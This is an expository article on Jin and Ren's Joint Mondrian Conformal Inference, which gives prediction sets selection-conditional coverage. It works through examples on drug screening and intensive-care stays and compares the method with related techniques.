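# Ying Jin and Zhimei Ren on selection-conditional coverage in conformal prediction

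## Why a valid prediction set can fail for the cases someone chooses

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique for measuring the uncertainty of any model's predictions. It turns each prediction into a *prediction set* of plausible outcome values, often an interval. The user picks an error rate α, say 10%, and the set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the model and whatever the distribution of the data. But that probability is an average over all cases, and people usually act on only some of them. A chemist orders laboratory tests for the molecules with the highest predicted activity, and a hospital calls in the patients with the highest predicted risk. The error rate for those selected cases can be several times α.

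In *Confidence on the focal*, Ying Jin and Zhimei Ren show how to build prediction sets whose guarantee holds for the chosen cases, with a method called Joint Mondrian Conformal Inference (JOMI). They posted the paper in March 2024, and the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society Series B* published it in 2025. Both studied for their doctorates at Stanford with the statistician Emmanuel Candès and are now assistant professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, Ren since 2023 and Jin since 2025.

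### Split conformal prediction

Jin and Ren start from split conformal prediction, the simplest version of the technique. It requires two separate batches of cases with known outcomes. The first batch trains the model. The second, the *calibration data*, is used only to measure how large the trained model's errors are. A *test unit* is a new case whose features X the analyst can see but whose outcome Y nobody knows yet.

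1. Choose a *nonconformity score* V(x, y), a number that is larger the worse a candidate outcome y fits the model's prediction at x. A common choice is the absolute error, the distance between y and the prediction.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration cases, using their known outcomes.
3. Add +∞ to this list of scores and find its (1 − α) quantile. In practice this is the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Call it q.
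4. Report every value y whose score V(X, y) is at most q. With the absolute error, this is the interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

As an invented example, suppose a model predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. With 99 calibration patients and α at 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 5 mmHg and the model predicts a drop of 12 mmHg for a new patient, the interval runs from 7 to 17 mmHg.

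The +∞ stands in for the test unit's own score, which the analyst cannot compute without the outcome. It affects the prediction set when there are too few calibration cases. With eight cases and α at 10%, for example, k is 9, the ninth smallest value on the list is +∞, and the prediction set contains every possible outcome.

The guarantee rests on one assumption, that the calibration cases and the test unit are *exchangeable*: their joint distribution does not change when someone reorders them. Independent draws from a single population satisfy this. Now imagine all n + 1 scores written on cards, the test unit's true score among them, with no names attached. Exchangeability makes each card equally likely to be the test unit's. The chance that its score is among the k smallest is therefore k/(n + 1), if there are no ties, and the true outcome lies in the prediction set exactly when that happens.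 Paulo C. Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives this exact figure. For the blood pressure example it is 90/100. Because k was rounded up, the figure never falls below 1 − α:

P(Y ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α,

where C is the prediction set. This is *marginal coverage*. The quality of the model plays no part in the argument. A bad model has large errors on the calibration data, which make q large and the sets wide.

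### What selection does to the guarantee

The card argument works only while nothing distinguishes the test unit from the calibration cases. Picking a test unit because of what the data show about it breaks that symmetry. The molecule with the highest prediction out of a thousand is not typical, and the model's error on it may be larger or smaller than its errors on calibration molecules that nobody picked for their predictions. Jin and Ren explain that the scores are no longer exchangeable given the selection, and that in general nobody knows how the selected unit's score is distributed among the others.

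Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of cases are easy and their prediction sets contain the truth 95% of the time, while the other 10% are hard and their sets contain it 45% of the time. Marginal coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.855 + 0.045, or 90%. A *selection rule*, meaning any procedure that decides from the data which test units receive attention, might pick only hard cases, and coverage among its picks would then be 45%. Collecting more calibration data of the same kind would not help, because the 90% figure is already correct. If the rule picks only easy cases, the error is harmless, since coverage is 95% and the sets are wider than they need to be.

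The error rate among selected cases has an upper limit, but a weak one. Misses among the selected cases cannot outnumber misses among all cases, so if a rule selects a given unit with probability p, the error rate given selection is at most α/p. At α = 10%, the limit is 20% for a rule that selects half the time and 100%, which is no protection, for a rule that selects a tenth of the time. Selection in practice is often closer to the second case, because a shortlist usually keeps only a small share of the candidates.

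Jin and Ren cite a finding from drug discovery as motivation. In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2023) used a deep learning model to build conformal prediction sets on a dataset of thousands of molecules, 3% of them active against an HIV target. By design, a set could be empty, contain only "active", or contain both "active" and "inactive". The obvious shortlist consists of the molecules whose set contains only "active". At a nominal error rate of 1%, more than 35% of those molecules were inactive (Jin and Ren say more than 30%). At a nominal 10%, about 80% were inactive.

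Marginal coverage held almost exactly throughout. At the 10% level, roughly nine in ten sets contained both answers and so could not be wrong. Nearly all of the permitted errors could therefore fall in the remaining tenth. If 80% of those sets were wrong, the overall error rate would still be only about 8%.

The shortlist was still much better than a random selection, which would have been 97% inactive. But more than 35% of its molecules were inactive, whereas a chemist relying on the stated error rate would have expected 1%. Lowering α does not reliably solve this, since Jin and Candès point out that the naive shortlist can contain too many inactive molecules however high the marginal confidence level.

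### Coverage given selection

What the chemist needs is a guarantee about the molecules on the shortlist. Jin and Ren call the selected units "focal" and require, for each test unit,

P(Y ∈ C | unit selected) ≥ 1 − α.

*Selection-conditional coverage* means that if we drew fresh calibration and test data many times and kept only the draws in which the rule selects a given unit, that unit's prediction set would contain the truth in at least a fraction 1 − α of them. For the rule that picks only hard cases, coverage would have to be 90% among those cases, so their sets would have to grow. If a rule always selects every unit, the requirement reduces to marginal coverage.

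Jin and Ren call this the weak form. Their strong form also conditions on a feature of the whole selected set, such as the number of units selected or even the exact list. The analyst specifies this feature beforehand. If a screening rule returns three molecules on some days and three hundred on others, coverage could be 90% across all days but poor on the short lists, and conditioning on the number selected rules that out.

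A stronger guarantee, 90% coverage at every value of the features, would solve the problem for each individual. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains its appeal with a doctor's forecasts. Under marginal coverage, forecasts that are right for 95% of patients overall could be wrong for every patient under 25, so long as older patients make up the difference. But the paper also restates a known result that any method achieving coverage at every feature value, with no assumptions on the distribution, must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every point where the features vary continuously. This is because outcomes might behave differently at exactly one feature value from how they behave nearby, and a finite dataset will usually contain no other case at that value. The limit still applies in recent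 work. For example, *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) gives only guarantees that hold approximately or as the data grow.

A weaker requirement is coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to run an ordinary conformal method at error rate αδ, which means using 99.5% sets instead of 95% sets when δ is 10%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better in expected length.

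Selection-conditional coverage avoids the impossibility results because it requires coverage given only one event, defined by a rule that the analyst knows and can rerun, rather than at every feature value or in every large subgroup at once. Jin and Ren describe it as a relaxed version of full conditional coverage that is achievable and still useful. Coverage at every feature value implies selection-conditional coverage when the cases are independent and the rule uses only the test units' features, but the implication can fail for the many real rules that also use the calibration outcomes.

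### The false coverage rate

Most earlier work on prediction sets after selection focused on a different measure, the *false coverage rate* (FCR), which Benjamini and Yekutieli introduced in 2005. The FCR is the share of selected units whose prediction sets miss the truth, averaged over repeated draws of the data, with the share counted as zero when the rule selects nothing. The usual aim is to keep the FCR at or below α.

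With a single test unit, this target is too easy to meet. The FCR is then the probability that the rule selects the unit *and* the set misses, which cannot exceed the probability that the set misses, so every marginally valid set meets the target. In the earlier example of easy and hard cases, a rule that selects the single test unit only if it is hard selects it 10% of the time. The set misses in 55% of those instances, so the FCR is 5.5%. This is below the 10% limit even though more than half of the selected cases have wrong sets, because draws in which the rule selects nothing count as zero error and lower the average.

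Jin and Ren note that the false coverage rate (FCR) also averages across units. If a rule always selects the same two units, and coverage is 80% for one and 100% for the other, the FCR is 10%, but a person relying on the first unit's set faces a 20% error rate.

Selection-conditional coverage that also conditions on the size of the selected set implies control of the FCR. Given that the set has size r > 0, each unit's chance of being both selected and missed is at most α times its chance of being selected. Summing over units shows that the expected number of misses is at most αr, so the expected share of selected units that are missed is at most α. Averaging over the possible sizes, with the empty selection contributing zero, gives an FCR of at most α times the probability that the rule selects anything. If a rule always selects the same number of units, conditioning on size adds no requirement.

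The weak form alone does not imply FCR control. The proof is a small counterexample with two test units, which Jin and Ren's 2024 preprint of *Confidence on the Focal* works out for general α. At α = 10% it is easiest to follow as 110 typical runs:

| Units selected | Runs | Prediction sets | Share of selected units missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 | All real numbers | 0% |
| Unit 1 only | 10 | Empty | 100% |
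| Unit 2 only | 10 | Empty | 100% |

The rule selects unit 1 in 100 runs, and its set contains the truth in 90 of them. Coverage given selection is therefore 90%, as required, and the same holds for unit 2. But in 20 of the 110 runs every selected unit has a wrong set, so the FCR is 20/110, or about 18%. The two measures differ because a run that selects both units counts towards the coverage of each, but only once towards the FCR. Conditioning on the number of units selected reveals the problem, since coverage is zero whenever the rule selects only one.

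Nobody would use sets like these, and the example shows only that the gap can exist. When the number of selected units is fairly stable, weak selection-conditional coverage keeps the FCR close to or below α. Jin and Ren report that their method usually controlled the FCR in their experiments.

Statisticians have long faced the choice between averaging over selections and conditioning on them. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) review inference after selection and trace concern about it back to Koopmans in 1949. In 1992, Breiman called the habit of choosing a question and answering it with the same data "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". The review's simplest case is the winner's curse, in which an analyst estimates many candidates, picks the one with the highest estimate, and reports its ordinary confidence interval. In the review's simulation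 with no real signal, a nominal 90% interval contained the winner's true mean less than 1% of the time.

They also simulated a contest with one best candidate and widened the intervals to allow for the number of candidates. Coverage rose to 98% overall but was only 81% when the wrong candidate had won, which is when a reliable interval would be most useful. Neufeld and colleagues therefore favour conditional guarantees, though they acknowledge that statisticians disagree and that conditioning can sometimes leave almost no power to detect anything. The methods they review concern fixed quantities, such as a candidate's true mean, and usually rely on assumptions about the distribution of the estimates. Jin and Ren predict the outcomes of individual cases, so they can assume exchangeability instead.

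## How the method works, shown on choosing the highest-scoring cases

JOMI differs from split conformal prediction only in which calibration scores it uses to compute the quantile. Jin and Ren drop the calibration cases that the selection has made incomparable with the selected unit. To decide which to keep, they put each calibration case in the selected unit's place and rerun the selection rule.

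1. Take a selected test unit and one calibration case, and swap them. The calibration case becomes a test unit with its outcome hidden, and the selected unit joins the calibration data.
2. Rerun the selection rule on the swapped data.
3. If the rule selects the same position again, now occupied by the calibration case, add that case to the *reference set*.
4. Repeat this for every calibration case.
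5. Build the prediction set as in split conformal prediction, but take the quantile over the scores of the reference set alone.

Each selected unit has its own reference set. To get the strong form of the guarantee, an analyst adds a condition to step 3, such as requiring that the swapped data also lead to the same number of selected units.

### A worked example

The most familiar selection rule is top-K, which takes the K test units with the highest scores. Suppose a hospital can review two of five new patients, whose risk scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It picks the two with the highest scores, 0.9 and 0.8. A model also predicts how many days each patient will stay, and the hospital wants a prediction interval for each of the two it picked.

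Swapping the patient at 0.9 with a past patient whose risk score is 0.6 changes the test scores to 0.6, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The rule still picks the first position, so the past patient enters the reference set. If the past patient's score is 0.4 instead, the two highest scores are 0.8 and 0.5, so the rule does not pick the first position and the past patient stays out. The cutoff for entering the reference set is 0.5, the highest score among the patients the hospital did not pick.

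Jin and Ren prove that this holds for top-K selection in general. Every selected unit has the same reference set, the calibration cases that score above the best unselected test unit, so a single cutoff replaces all the reruns. A successful swap also leaves the list of selected positions unchanged, so the strong form requires nothing extra. An earlier method designed for rankings of this kind produces the same prediction sets.

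Say the hospital has 20 past patients. Nine have risk scores above 0.5, and the model's errors on them, in days, were 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.5. On the other eleven, all below 0.5, the errors were 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. At α = 20% the intervals extend this far on either side of the prediction:

| Method | Calibration cases used | Error taken as the bound | Half-width |
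|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | 20 | 17th smallest | 1.1 days |
| JOMI, two highest risk scores | 9 | 8th smallest | 1.8 days |
| JOMI, two lowest risk scores | 11 | 10th smallest | 0.6 days |

The ordinary interval is too narrow for the patients the hospital picked, because three of the nine comparable past patients had errors above 1.1 days. If the hospital instead picked the two patients with the lowest scores, as in the last row, the reference set would be the other eleven patients, and JOMI's interval would be about half as wide as the ordinary one.

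### Rules that use the calibration outcomes

The hospital's rule uses only risk scores, which the hospital knows for everyone. Other rules also use the outcomes of the calibration cases. The swap is harder under those rules because it moves the selected unit into the calibration data, where every case needs an outcome, and the selected unit's outcome is unknown.

Jin and Ren replace the unknown outcome with a candidate value y and rerun the rule, so the reference set can depend on y. Suppose a rule flags a patient whose predicted stay is longer than the average actual stay of past patients. Three past patients stayed 2, 4 and 6 days, so the rule flags a new patient with a predicted stay of 7 days because 7 exceeds the average of 4. Swapping the new patient with the past patient who stayed 6 days changes the average to (2 + 4 + y)/3. That past patient's predicted stay was 5 days, which exceeds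 the new average only if y is less than 9. The past patient therefore belongs to the reference set for a candidate stay of 8 days but not for one of 10.

Each candidate y has its own reference set and quantile, and y enters the prediction set if its score is at most that quantile. With two possible outcomes, such as active and inactive, this takes two passes through the calibration data. A continuous outcome has infinitely many candidates, so the general method is impractical unless the selection rule has structure that narrows them down. When the rule uses only features, y has no effect on the selection, so one pass is enough.

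### The coverage theorem

Jin and Ren's main theorem guarantees selection-conditional coverage of at least 1 − α under two conditions:

- The selection rule ignores the order of the calibration data.
- The calibration cases and the test unit are exchangeable, given the features of the other test units.

As with marginal coverage, independent draws from a single population are enough, and the model can be poor. If the nonconformity scores have no ties, the theorem also limits how far coverage can exceed the target:

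1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C | unit selected) ≤ 1 − α + E[1/(1 + |R|)],

where |R| is the number of cases in the reference set, computed with the true outcome. With nine reference cases the excess is at most 10 percentage points, and with 99 it is at most one.

The proof extends the card argument for ordinary conformal prediction. The n calibration cases and the test unit, with its true outcome, go into a bag without any record of which is which, while the other test units stay fixed. Each of the n + 1 cases then takes the test position in turn, and the rule is rerun each time. If s of them are selected when in that position, the contents of the bag alone determine which s they are, because the rule ignores the order of the calibration data.

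By exchangeability, each case in the bag has probability 1/(n + 1) of being the real test unit, so the probability of selection is s/(n + 1). Given selection, each of the s cases is the test unit with probability [1/(n + 1)] / [s/(n + 1)] = 1/s. The test unit's score is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the s scores, and the usual quantile argument applies to this smaller group, which consists of the test unit and the reference set for the true outcome. The reference sets for false candidates affect the size of the prediction set but not whether it contains the true outcome.

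The first condition fails when cases arrive one at a time and earlier decisions influence later ones. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules*, remove the need for this condition by reordering the whole dataset, whereas JOMI swaps only two cases. Their method keeps the reorderings that lead to the same selection decision and compares the scores that land in the test position. When the selection rule ignores order, their method reduces to JOMI.

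### The exact version

Coverage can exceed 1 − α because the quantile has to be one of the observed scores. Jin and Ren also give a randomized version whose coverage is exactly 1 − α, even with ties. For a candidate y, let B be the number of reference scores below the candidate's score and T the number equal to it, and draw U uniformly between 0 and 1. The prediction set keeps y if

(B + U × (1 + T)) / (1 + |R|) ≤ 1 − α.

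The paper's formula counts the reference scores *above* the candidate's, which appears to be a misprint. Taken literally, it would keep the outcomes that fit the model's prediction worst and discard the best. Coverage would still be exactly 1 − α, because the true score's rank is uniform whether one counts from the top or the bottom, so checking the proof would not expose the error. Counting the scores below the candidate's matches both the deterministic set and the standard rule that Zheng and Jin state, which keeps y when the share of scores at least as large as the candidate's exceeds α.

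With the hospital's nine reference patients and α set to 25%, the deterministic version uses the 8th smallest error, 1.8 days, and covers 80%. The randomized version uses 1.8 days half the time and the 7th smallest error, 1.4 days, the other half. Its coverage averages the requested 75%, but two analysts with the same data can report different intervals.

### The link to Mondrian conformal prediction

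The "Mondrian" in JOMI's name refers to Mondrian conformal prediction, which Vovk, Lindsay and Nouretdinov introduced in 2003. This method sorts cases into categories and calibrates each prediction only on cases from the same category. If the categories are age groups, for instance, a child's interval depends only on errors the model made on other children. This gives the stated coverage within each category.

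Selection can also be treated as a category, with the values "selected" and "not selected". Jin and Ren show that JOMI coincides with the Mondrian method when there is one test unit and the rule treats it and the calibration cases alike. Most real selection rules treat them differently. For example, a rule that picks the best two of five new patients assigns no category to past patients, because it chooses only among the new ones. The swap assigns a past patient to a category according to whether the rule would have picked that patient in a new patient's place. The "joint" in JOMI's name refers to handling calibration and test cases together in this way.

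### How many reference cases are needed

Restricting the calibration data can leave too few reference cases for a finite bound. With r reference cases, the bound is finite only if (1 − α)(r + 1) is at most r, so r must be at least 1/α − 1. That is nine cases at α = 10%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. The hospital has exactly nine, so at α = 10% its half-width is the largest of their errors, 2.5 days.

For top-K selection from m test units, each calibration case has probability (K + 1)/(m + 1) of entering the reference set, provided that calibration and test cases come from the same population. A chemist who shortlists 20 of 2,000 molecules would therefore need about 860 calibration molecules to get nine reference cases on average, and more to be reasonably sure of at least nine.

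Stricter matching makes the shortage of calibration cases worse. In *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, Sale and Ramdas (2025) studied cases that arrive in sequence. They used a strategy that keeps a calibration case only if every earlier selection rule would have treated it and the new case alike. In a simulation with 30 earlier cases, the strategy achieved the intended coverage, but about 18% of its intervals were infinitely long, even though the allowed error rate was 40%, far higher than most users would accept.

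### The HIV screening experiment

Jin and Ren tested top-K selection on 41,127 compounds screened for activity against HIV. They trained a small neural network on 20% of the compounds and split the rest equally into calibration and test data, about 16,450 each. They trained the network ten times and made 100 random splits each time, for 1,000 runs. In each run they selected the K compounds with the highest predictions, and separately the K with the lowest, for values of K from 20 to 15,000.

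Ordinary prediction sets erred in different directions depending on the nonconformity score. The main experiment used the adaptive prediction sets (APS) score, which Romano, Sesia and Candès introduced in 2020. With this score, the ordinary sets missed the true label too often for the compounds with the lowest predictions and less often than allowed for those with the highest. The pattern reversed with a simpler score, one minus the probability the network gave the candidate label.

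The way the scores are calculated probably explains the reversal. The common form of the APS score adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely label down to the candidate. A compound with a 1% predicted chance of being active therefore scores 0.99 for "inactive" and 1 for "active", while one with a 40% chance scores 0.6 and 1. With a cutoff of 0.95, the first compound gets an empty set, even though the network is almost certain about it, and the second gets "inactive". Under the simpler score, the first compound scores 0.01 for "inactive", and the second scores 0.4 for "inactive" and 0.6 for "active", so with a cutoff of 0.3 the second compound gets the empty set instead.

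In the experiment, the ordinary APS sets for the lowest predictions were empty at α = 80%, a level too lax for practical use but useful as a test. An empty set is always wrong, but the overall guarantee still held because the sets for the other compounds contained the true label far more often than the required 20% of the time.

JOMI met its coverage target for both the highest- and lowest-ranked compounds, with both scores. With the APS score, its deterministic version covered visibly more than required, which Jin and Ren attribute to discretization, and the randomized version removed the excess. Results were similar when calibration and test compounds were ranked together and when the cutoff was taken from the calibration compounds. The preprint adds a test in which the outcome was a continuous measure of how strongly a drug binds to its target. The ordinary intervals were too short for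 the highest predictions and too long for the lowest, while JOMI's coverage was close to exact for both.

The experiment also included an older remedy, the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which keeps all the calibration data and builds each selected unit's set at a higher confidence level. Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2022), in *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals*, show that even in ideal conditions the correction cannot use an error rate above α times the share of units selected. When 20 of 16,450 compounds are selected at α = 10%, this limit is about 0.012%. In Jin and Ren's runs, the correction's sets covered the selected compounds often enough but were much larger than JOMI's. The correction can only enlarge the ordinary sets, even where they are already too large.

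### Selecting under a budget

Real shortlists often depend on cost as well as predicted value. Suppose a laboratory has a budget of 10 and three candidates: A, with a prediction of 0.9 and a cost of 4; B, with 0.8 and 5; and C, with 0.6 and 3. The laboratory works down from the highest prediction and stops at the first candidate it cannot afford, so it selects A and B at a total cost of 9.

A calibration case with a prediction of 0.7 and a cost of 6 belongs to B's reference set but not to A's. If it replaces A, it ranks behind B and would bring the total cost to 11, so the laboratory stops before reaching it. If it replaces B, it ranks behind A and brings the total to exactly 10, so the laboratory selects it. No single cutoff on the predictions could reproduce this difference, so the general method reruns the selection rule for each swap.

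Jin and Ren tested a budget rule on the HIV data, with 2,500 calibration and 2,500 test compounds. The data contain no development costs, so they generated artificial ones that tended to rise with predicted activity. Over 500 runs, ordinary conformal sets missed the true label too often with the simpler score and too rarely with the APS score. JOMI's coverage was close to the target level with both scores, and the Benjamini–Yekutieli sets were again too large. Runs that selected more compounds tended to have larger reference sets.

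The false coverage rate (FCR) was misleading here. For the ordinary sets, it was much lower than the error rate among selected compounds, because the budget rule sometimes selected no compounds and such runs count as error-free in the FCR.

The selection rule can also be an optimization program whose workings the analyst does not know. Jin and Ren mention software that proposes the next batch of drugs to test, and the screening of job candidates under budget and diversity constraints. As long as the program does not use the calibration outcomes, the analyst can apply JOMI just by rerunning the program on swapped data. A program that makes random choices also works if the analyst holds those choices fixed across the reruns.

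Jin and Ren tested this on hospital records, selecting intensive-care patients to maximize their total predicted stay within a budget. This is the knapsack problem, for which no fast exact method is known, so they used an approximate solver. The guarantee still holds because it applies to whatever the solver selects, optimal or not. Ordinary intervals again missed too often, while JOMI's coverage matched the target. The main drawback is computing time, because with 3,000 calibration patients, each selected patient requires 3,000 further runs of the solver.

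## Cases chosen by a statistical test or by their first prediction set

When a selection rule uses the calibration outcomes, JOMI may need a different reference set for every candidate outcome. Jin and Ren found shortcuts for two common kinds of rule: statistical tests for high outcomes, and filters on an ordinary prediction set, such as keeping only cases with short intervals.

### Conformal selection

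Jin and Candès designed *conformal selection* for shortlists like the HIV one, where far too many of the molecules that appeared active were inactive. The user sets a threshold c, which may differ between units, and wants to find the units whose outcome Y exceeds it. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of selected units with Y ≤ c, where the share counts as zero if the procedure selects nothing. Conformal selection keeps the FDR at or below a level q that the user chooses.

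Each unit first gets a score for how far its prediction exceeds the threshold, for example the prediction minus c. Each test unit then gets a *conformal p-value*. In the version Jin and Ren use, which slightly modifies the original, this is

p = (1 + F) / (n + 1),

where F is the number of calibration cases that failed to exceed their threshold but scored at least as high as the test unit. A small p-value means that few failures looked this promising. If the test unit is itself a failure, then 1 + F is its rank among all the failures, counted from the most promising. By exchangeability it is no more likely than any other case to hold a top rank, so for any t the probability that a unit fails *and* has p ≤ t is at most t. Jin and Candès also describe their original p-value as the smallest error rate at which a one-sided conformal interval for Y excludes c.

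Selecting every unit with a p-value below 5% would not control the FDR. Among 1,000 molecules, up to 50 inactive ones could pass on average, possibly more than the number of active ones. Conformal selection therefore uses a cutoff that Benjamini and Hochberg proposed in 1995. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, and selects those k units. With a cutoff of kq/m, the expected number of failures that pass is at most about m × kq/m = kq, which is a fraction q of the k units selected. This argument is rough because k depends on the data and the p-values share the same calibration cases, but Jin and Candès prove that the FDR guarantee holds.

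The guarantee does not cover how many of the good candidates are shortlisted. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) argues that the procedure is likely to miss many of them because conformal p-values tend to be more conservative than ideal ones. The FDR also does not measure how active any one selected molecule is. For that, the chemist needs a prediction set that accounts for the selection.

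### Why two reference sets are enough

In an invented example, a chemist wants molecules with a binding affinity above 7 and accepts an FDR of 25%. A model predicts affinities of 9.5, 9.0, 8.6, 8.2 and 7.4 for five of ten new molecules, and less than 5 for the rest. The calibration data are 19 molecules, 12 of which have affinities of 7 or less. For those 12, the model predicted 8.4 for one, 6.9 for another, and between 5 and 6.8 for the rest.

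The five smallest p-values are 1/20, 1/20, 1/20, 2/20 and 2/20. For k = 5 the cutoff is 5 × 0.25/10 = 0.125, so all five molecules pass. The other five have p-values of 13/20 and do not pass.

To build a prediction set for the new molecule, which has a predicted affinity of 8.6, JOMI swaps it with each old molecule in turn. One old molecule had a predicted affinity of 8.1 and an actual affinity above 7. If the candidate affinity for the new molecule is 8, the swap replaces one success in the calibration data with another. The failures are unchanged, so the rule still selects the old molecule in the test position. If the candidate is 6.8, the calibration data gain a failure with a prediction of 8.6. The p-values of the molecules with predictions of 8.2, 8.1 and 7.4 rise to 3/20, so the rule selects only the two at 9.5 and 9.0, and the old molecule stays out of the reference set.

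Any other candidate above 7 would give the same result as 8, and any other candidate at or below 7 the same result as 6.8, because the p-values depend on an outcome only through whether it exceeds the threshold. Two reference sets therefore cover every candidate. Suppose the seven old molecules that succeeded all had predictions above 7.4, four of them above 8.6. With plausible errors for each, the sets at α = 20% might be:

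| Candidate affinity | Old molecules in the reference set | Largest error allowed | Candidates kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 7 | 7 successes, 2 failures | 1.2 | 7.4 to 9.8 |
| 7 or below | 4 successes, 1 failure | 2.0 | 6.6 to 7.0 |

The prediction set is two intervals with a gap between 7.0 and 7.4. It includes 6.8 but not 7.2, even though 7.2 is closer to the prediction of 8.6, because JOMI compares the two values with different groups of old molecules. A chemist can fill in the gap, because adding values to a set never lowers its coverage.

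Such gaps seem to be rare. In their preprint, Jin and Ren tested JOMI on pairs of drugs and protein targets, with a separate threshold for each target. JOMI very rarely returned two intervals, and its coverage was close to exact, while ordinary intervals missed the true value too often.

The shortcut also works with a fixed p-value cutoff, and with any cutoff that depends only on how many calibration failures and test units score above each level. A fixed cutoff is useful when even one false discovery would have serious consequences, as in diagnosing a disease.

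### The HIV experiment with conformal selection

*Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (Bao, Huo and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier method for this kind of selection. The method applies the selection procedure to both the calibration and the test cases, then computes the quantile from the calibration cases that pass. This is the ranking method that matches JOMI for top-K selection, where it controls the false coverage rate (FCR) exactly. When the rule uses the calibration set in a way that treats calibration and test cases differently, Bao and colleagues prove only bounds on the FCR, under mild assumptions about the distribution.

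The chemist's example shows why exactness is harder here. Applying the cutoff of 7.4 to the old molecules would keep the same eight for every candidate affinity, but the swap shows that some of them are comparable with the new molecule only if the new molecule's true affinity exceeds 7.

Jin and Ren compared the methods on the HIV data in 1,000 runs, with FDR levels from 0.2 to 0.9. At α = 10%, ordinary prediction sets missed the true label too often with both nonconformity scores. At α = 80%, they still missed it too often with the simpler score, but included it more often than required with the adaptive prediction sets (APS) score.

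JOMI met its coverage target in every setting, though its deterministic version again covered somewhat more than necessary with the APS score. The method of Bao and colleagues usually produced larger sets and appeared too conservative. Jin and Ren conjecture that JOMI does better because it chooses its reference cases more carefully. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction was also too conservative.

JOMI's prediction sets were smaller than the earlier method's in this experiment, but its coverage was no better, and Jin and Ren acknowledge that the earlier method performed reasonably in its own tests. JOMI's theorem guarantees that coverage will also hold on untested data. JOMI also allows a different threshold for each unit, as in the drug–target test, where they say the earlier method does not apply.

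### Choosing cases by a preliminary prediction set

Some users run ordinary conformal prediction first and then decide which cases to trust. A hospital might plan beds around the patients whose predicted stay has a short interval and ask a doctor to assess the others. Or a company might stock up on products whose whole interval for future demand lies above some level. Both selections depend on the calibration outcomes, which determine how wide the intervals are.

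In Jin and Ren's method, the user selects units based on their *preliminary* prediction sets, built at an error rate β, and then reports final sets built at an error rate α. The two stages can use different nonconformity scores.

The cutoff for the preliminary set is η, the K-th smallest calibration score, where K follows from β as in split conformal prediction. Once η is known, a unit's features determine its preliminary set and therefore whether the rule selects it. Swapping a calibration case with the selected unit removes one score from the calibration list and adds another, so the K-th smallest score can move by at most one place. There are three possibilities for the added score, which belongs to the selected unit with candidate outcome y:

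- It lies below the (K − 1)-th smallest score. The new cutoff is then either η or the score just below it, depending on which calibration case left the list.
- It lies above the (K + 1)-th smallest score. The new cutoff is then either η or the score just above it.
- It lies between those two scores. The new cutoff can then be the added score itself, which varies continuously with y.

The first two possibilities need only one reference set each. The third would need a separate check for every candidate, so the fast version of JOMI skips the checks and keeps all of those candidates. Its prediction set therefore always contains the exact set, and any extra candidates have scores between the two neighbouring scores. With 3,000 calibration cases and β at 10%, these are the 2,700th and 2,702nd smallest scores, which are usually very close together.

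Splitting the calibration data simplifies the calculation further, if the user is willing to change the selection rule slightly. One part sets η and the other supplies the errors, so swaps involving the second part do not change η. The reference set is then the cases in the second part that pass the same filter. The disadvantage is that each stage has fewer cases.

### The intensive-care experiments

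Jin and Ren tested two filters of this kind on the hospital records from their knapsack experiment, which come from the MIMIC-IV database. The outcome was again the number of days a patient spent in intensive care. Each of 500 runs used 3,000 calibration patients and 2,000 test patients, with error rates from 10% to 90%. The preliminary score was the absolute error divided by the model's estimate of the spread of outcomes for that patient, so patients with a larger estimated spread got longer intervals.

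With the first filter, the hospital trusts a patient's interval only if it is at most five days long. Ordinary intervals for these patients could contain the true stay less often than the target rate, because an interval is short when the model's estimate of the spread is low, and some of those estimates are low by mistake. JOMI lengthened the intervals, and almost every set was still a single interval. Its coverage closely matched the target, which suggests that the extra values in the fast version made little difference.

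The second filter picks patients whose interval has an upper bound below six days, so they seem likely to leave soon. Ordinary intervals tended to miss too often when α was small, the range most users care about. JOMI again matched the target, but at large α it sometimes returned several separate segments.

The segments probably arise because the fast version always keeps the candidates whose scores are close to η. These candidates form thin strips at the two ends of the preliminary interval. The strips merge into the final set when it is longer than the preliminary one, but remain separate pieces when it is shorter. JOMI would therefore be more likely to return several segments when the ordinary intervals are already long enough.

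### Whether to separate selection from reporting

Lengthening an interval can remove the reason for choosing it. Suppose a hospital trusts a patient's preliminary interval of 1 to 5.5 days because its length is under the five-day limit. If JOMI's interval runs from 0 to 7 days, it exceeds that limit. Likewise, the chemist chose the molecule at 8.6 because its affinity seemed to exceed 7, but its final set includes values from 6.6 to 7.0.

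In *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024) object that JOMI's sets may include the threshold for some units that conformal selection picked.

Jin and Ren accept that this can happen but call it a desired feature. In their setting, the selection rule is given, and the final set is meant to describe the uncertainty about the cases it picks, to inform further decisions. They say a user who needs the final sets to have a particular property should change the selection procedure instead, and they cite Gazin and colleagues for ways to do that.

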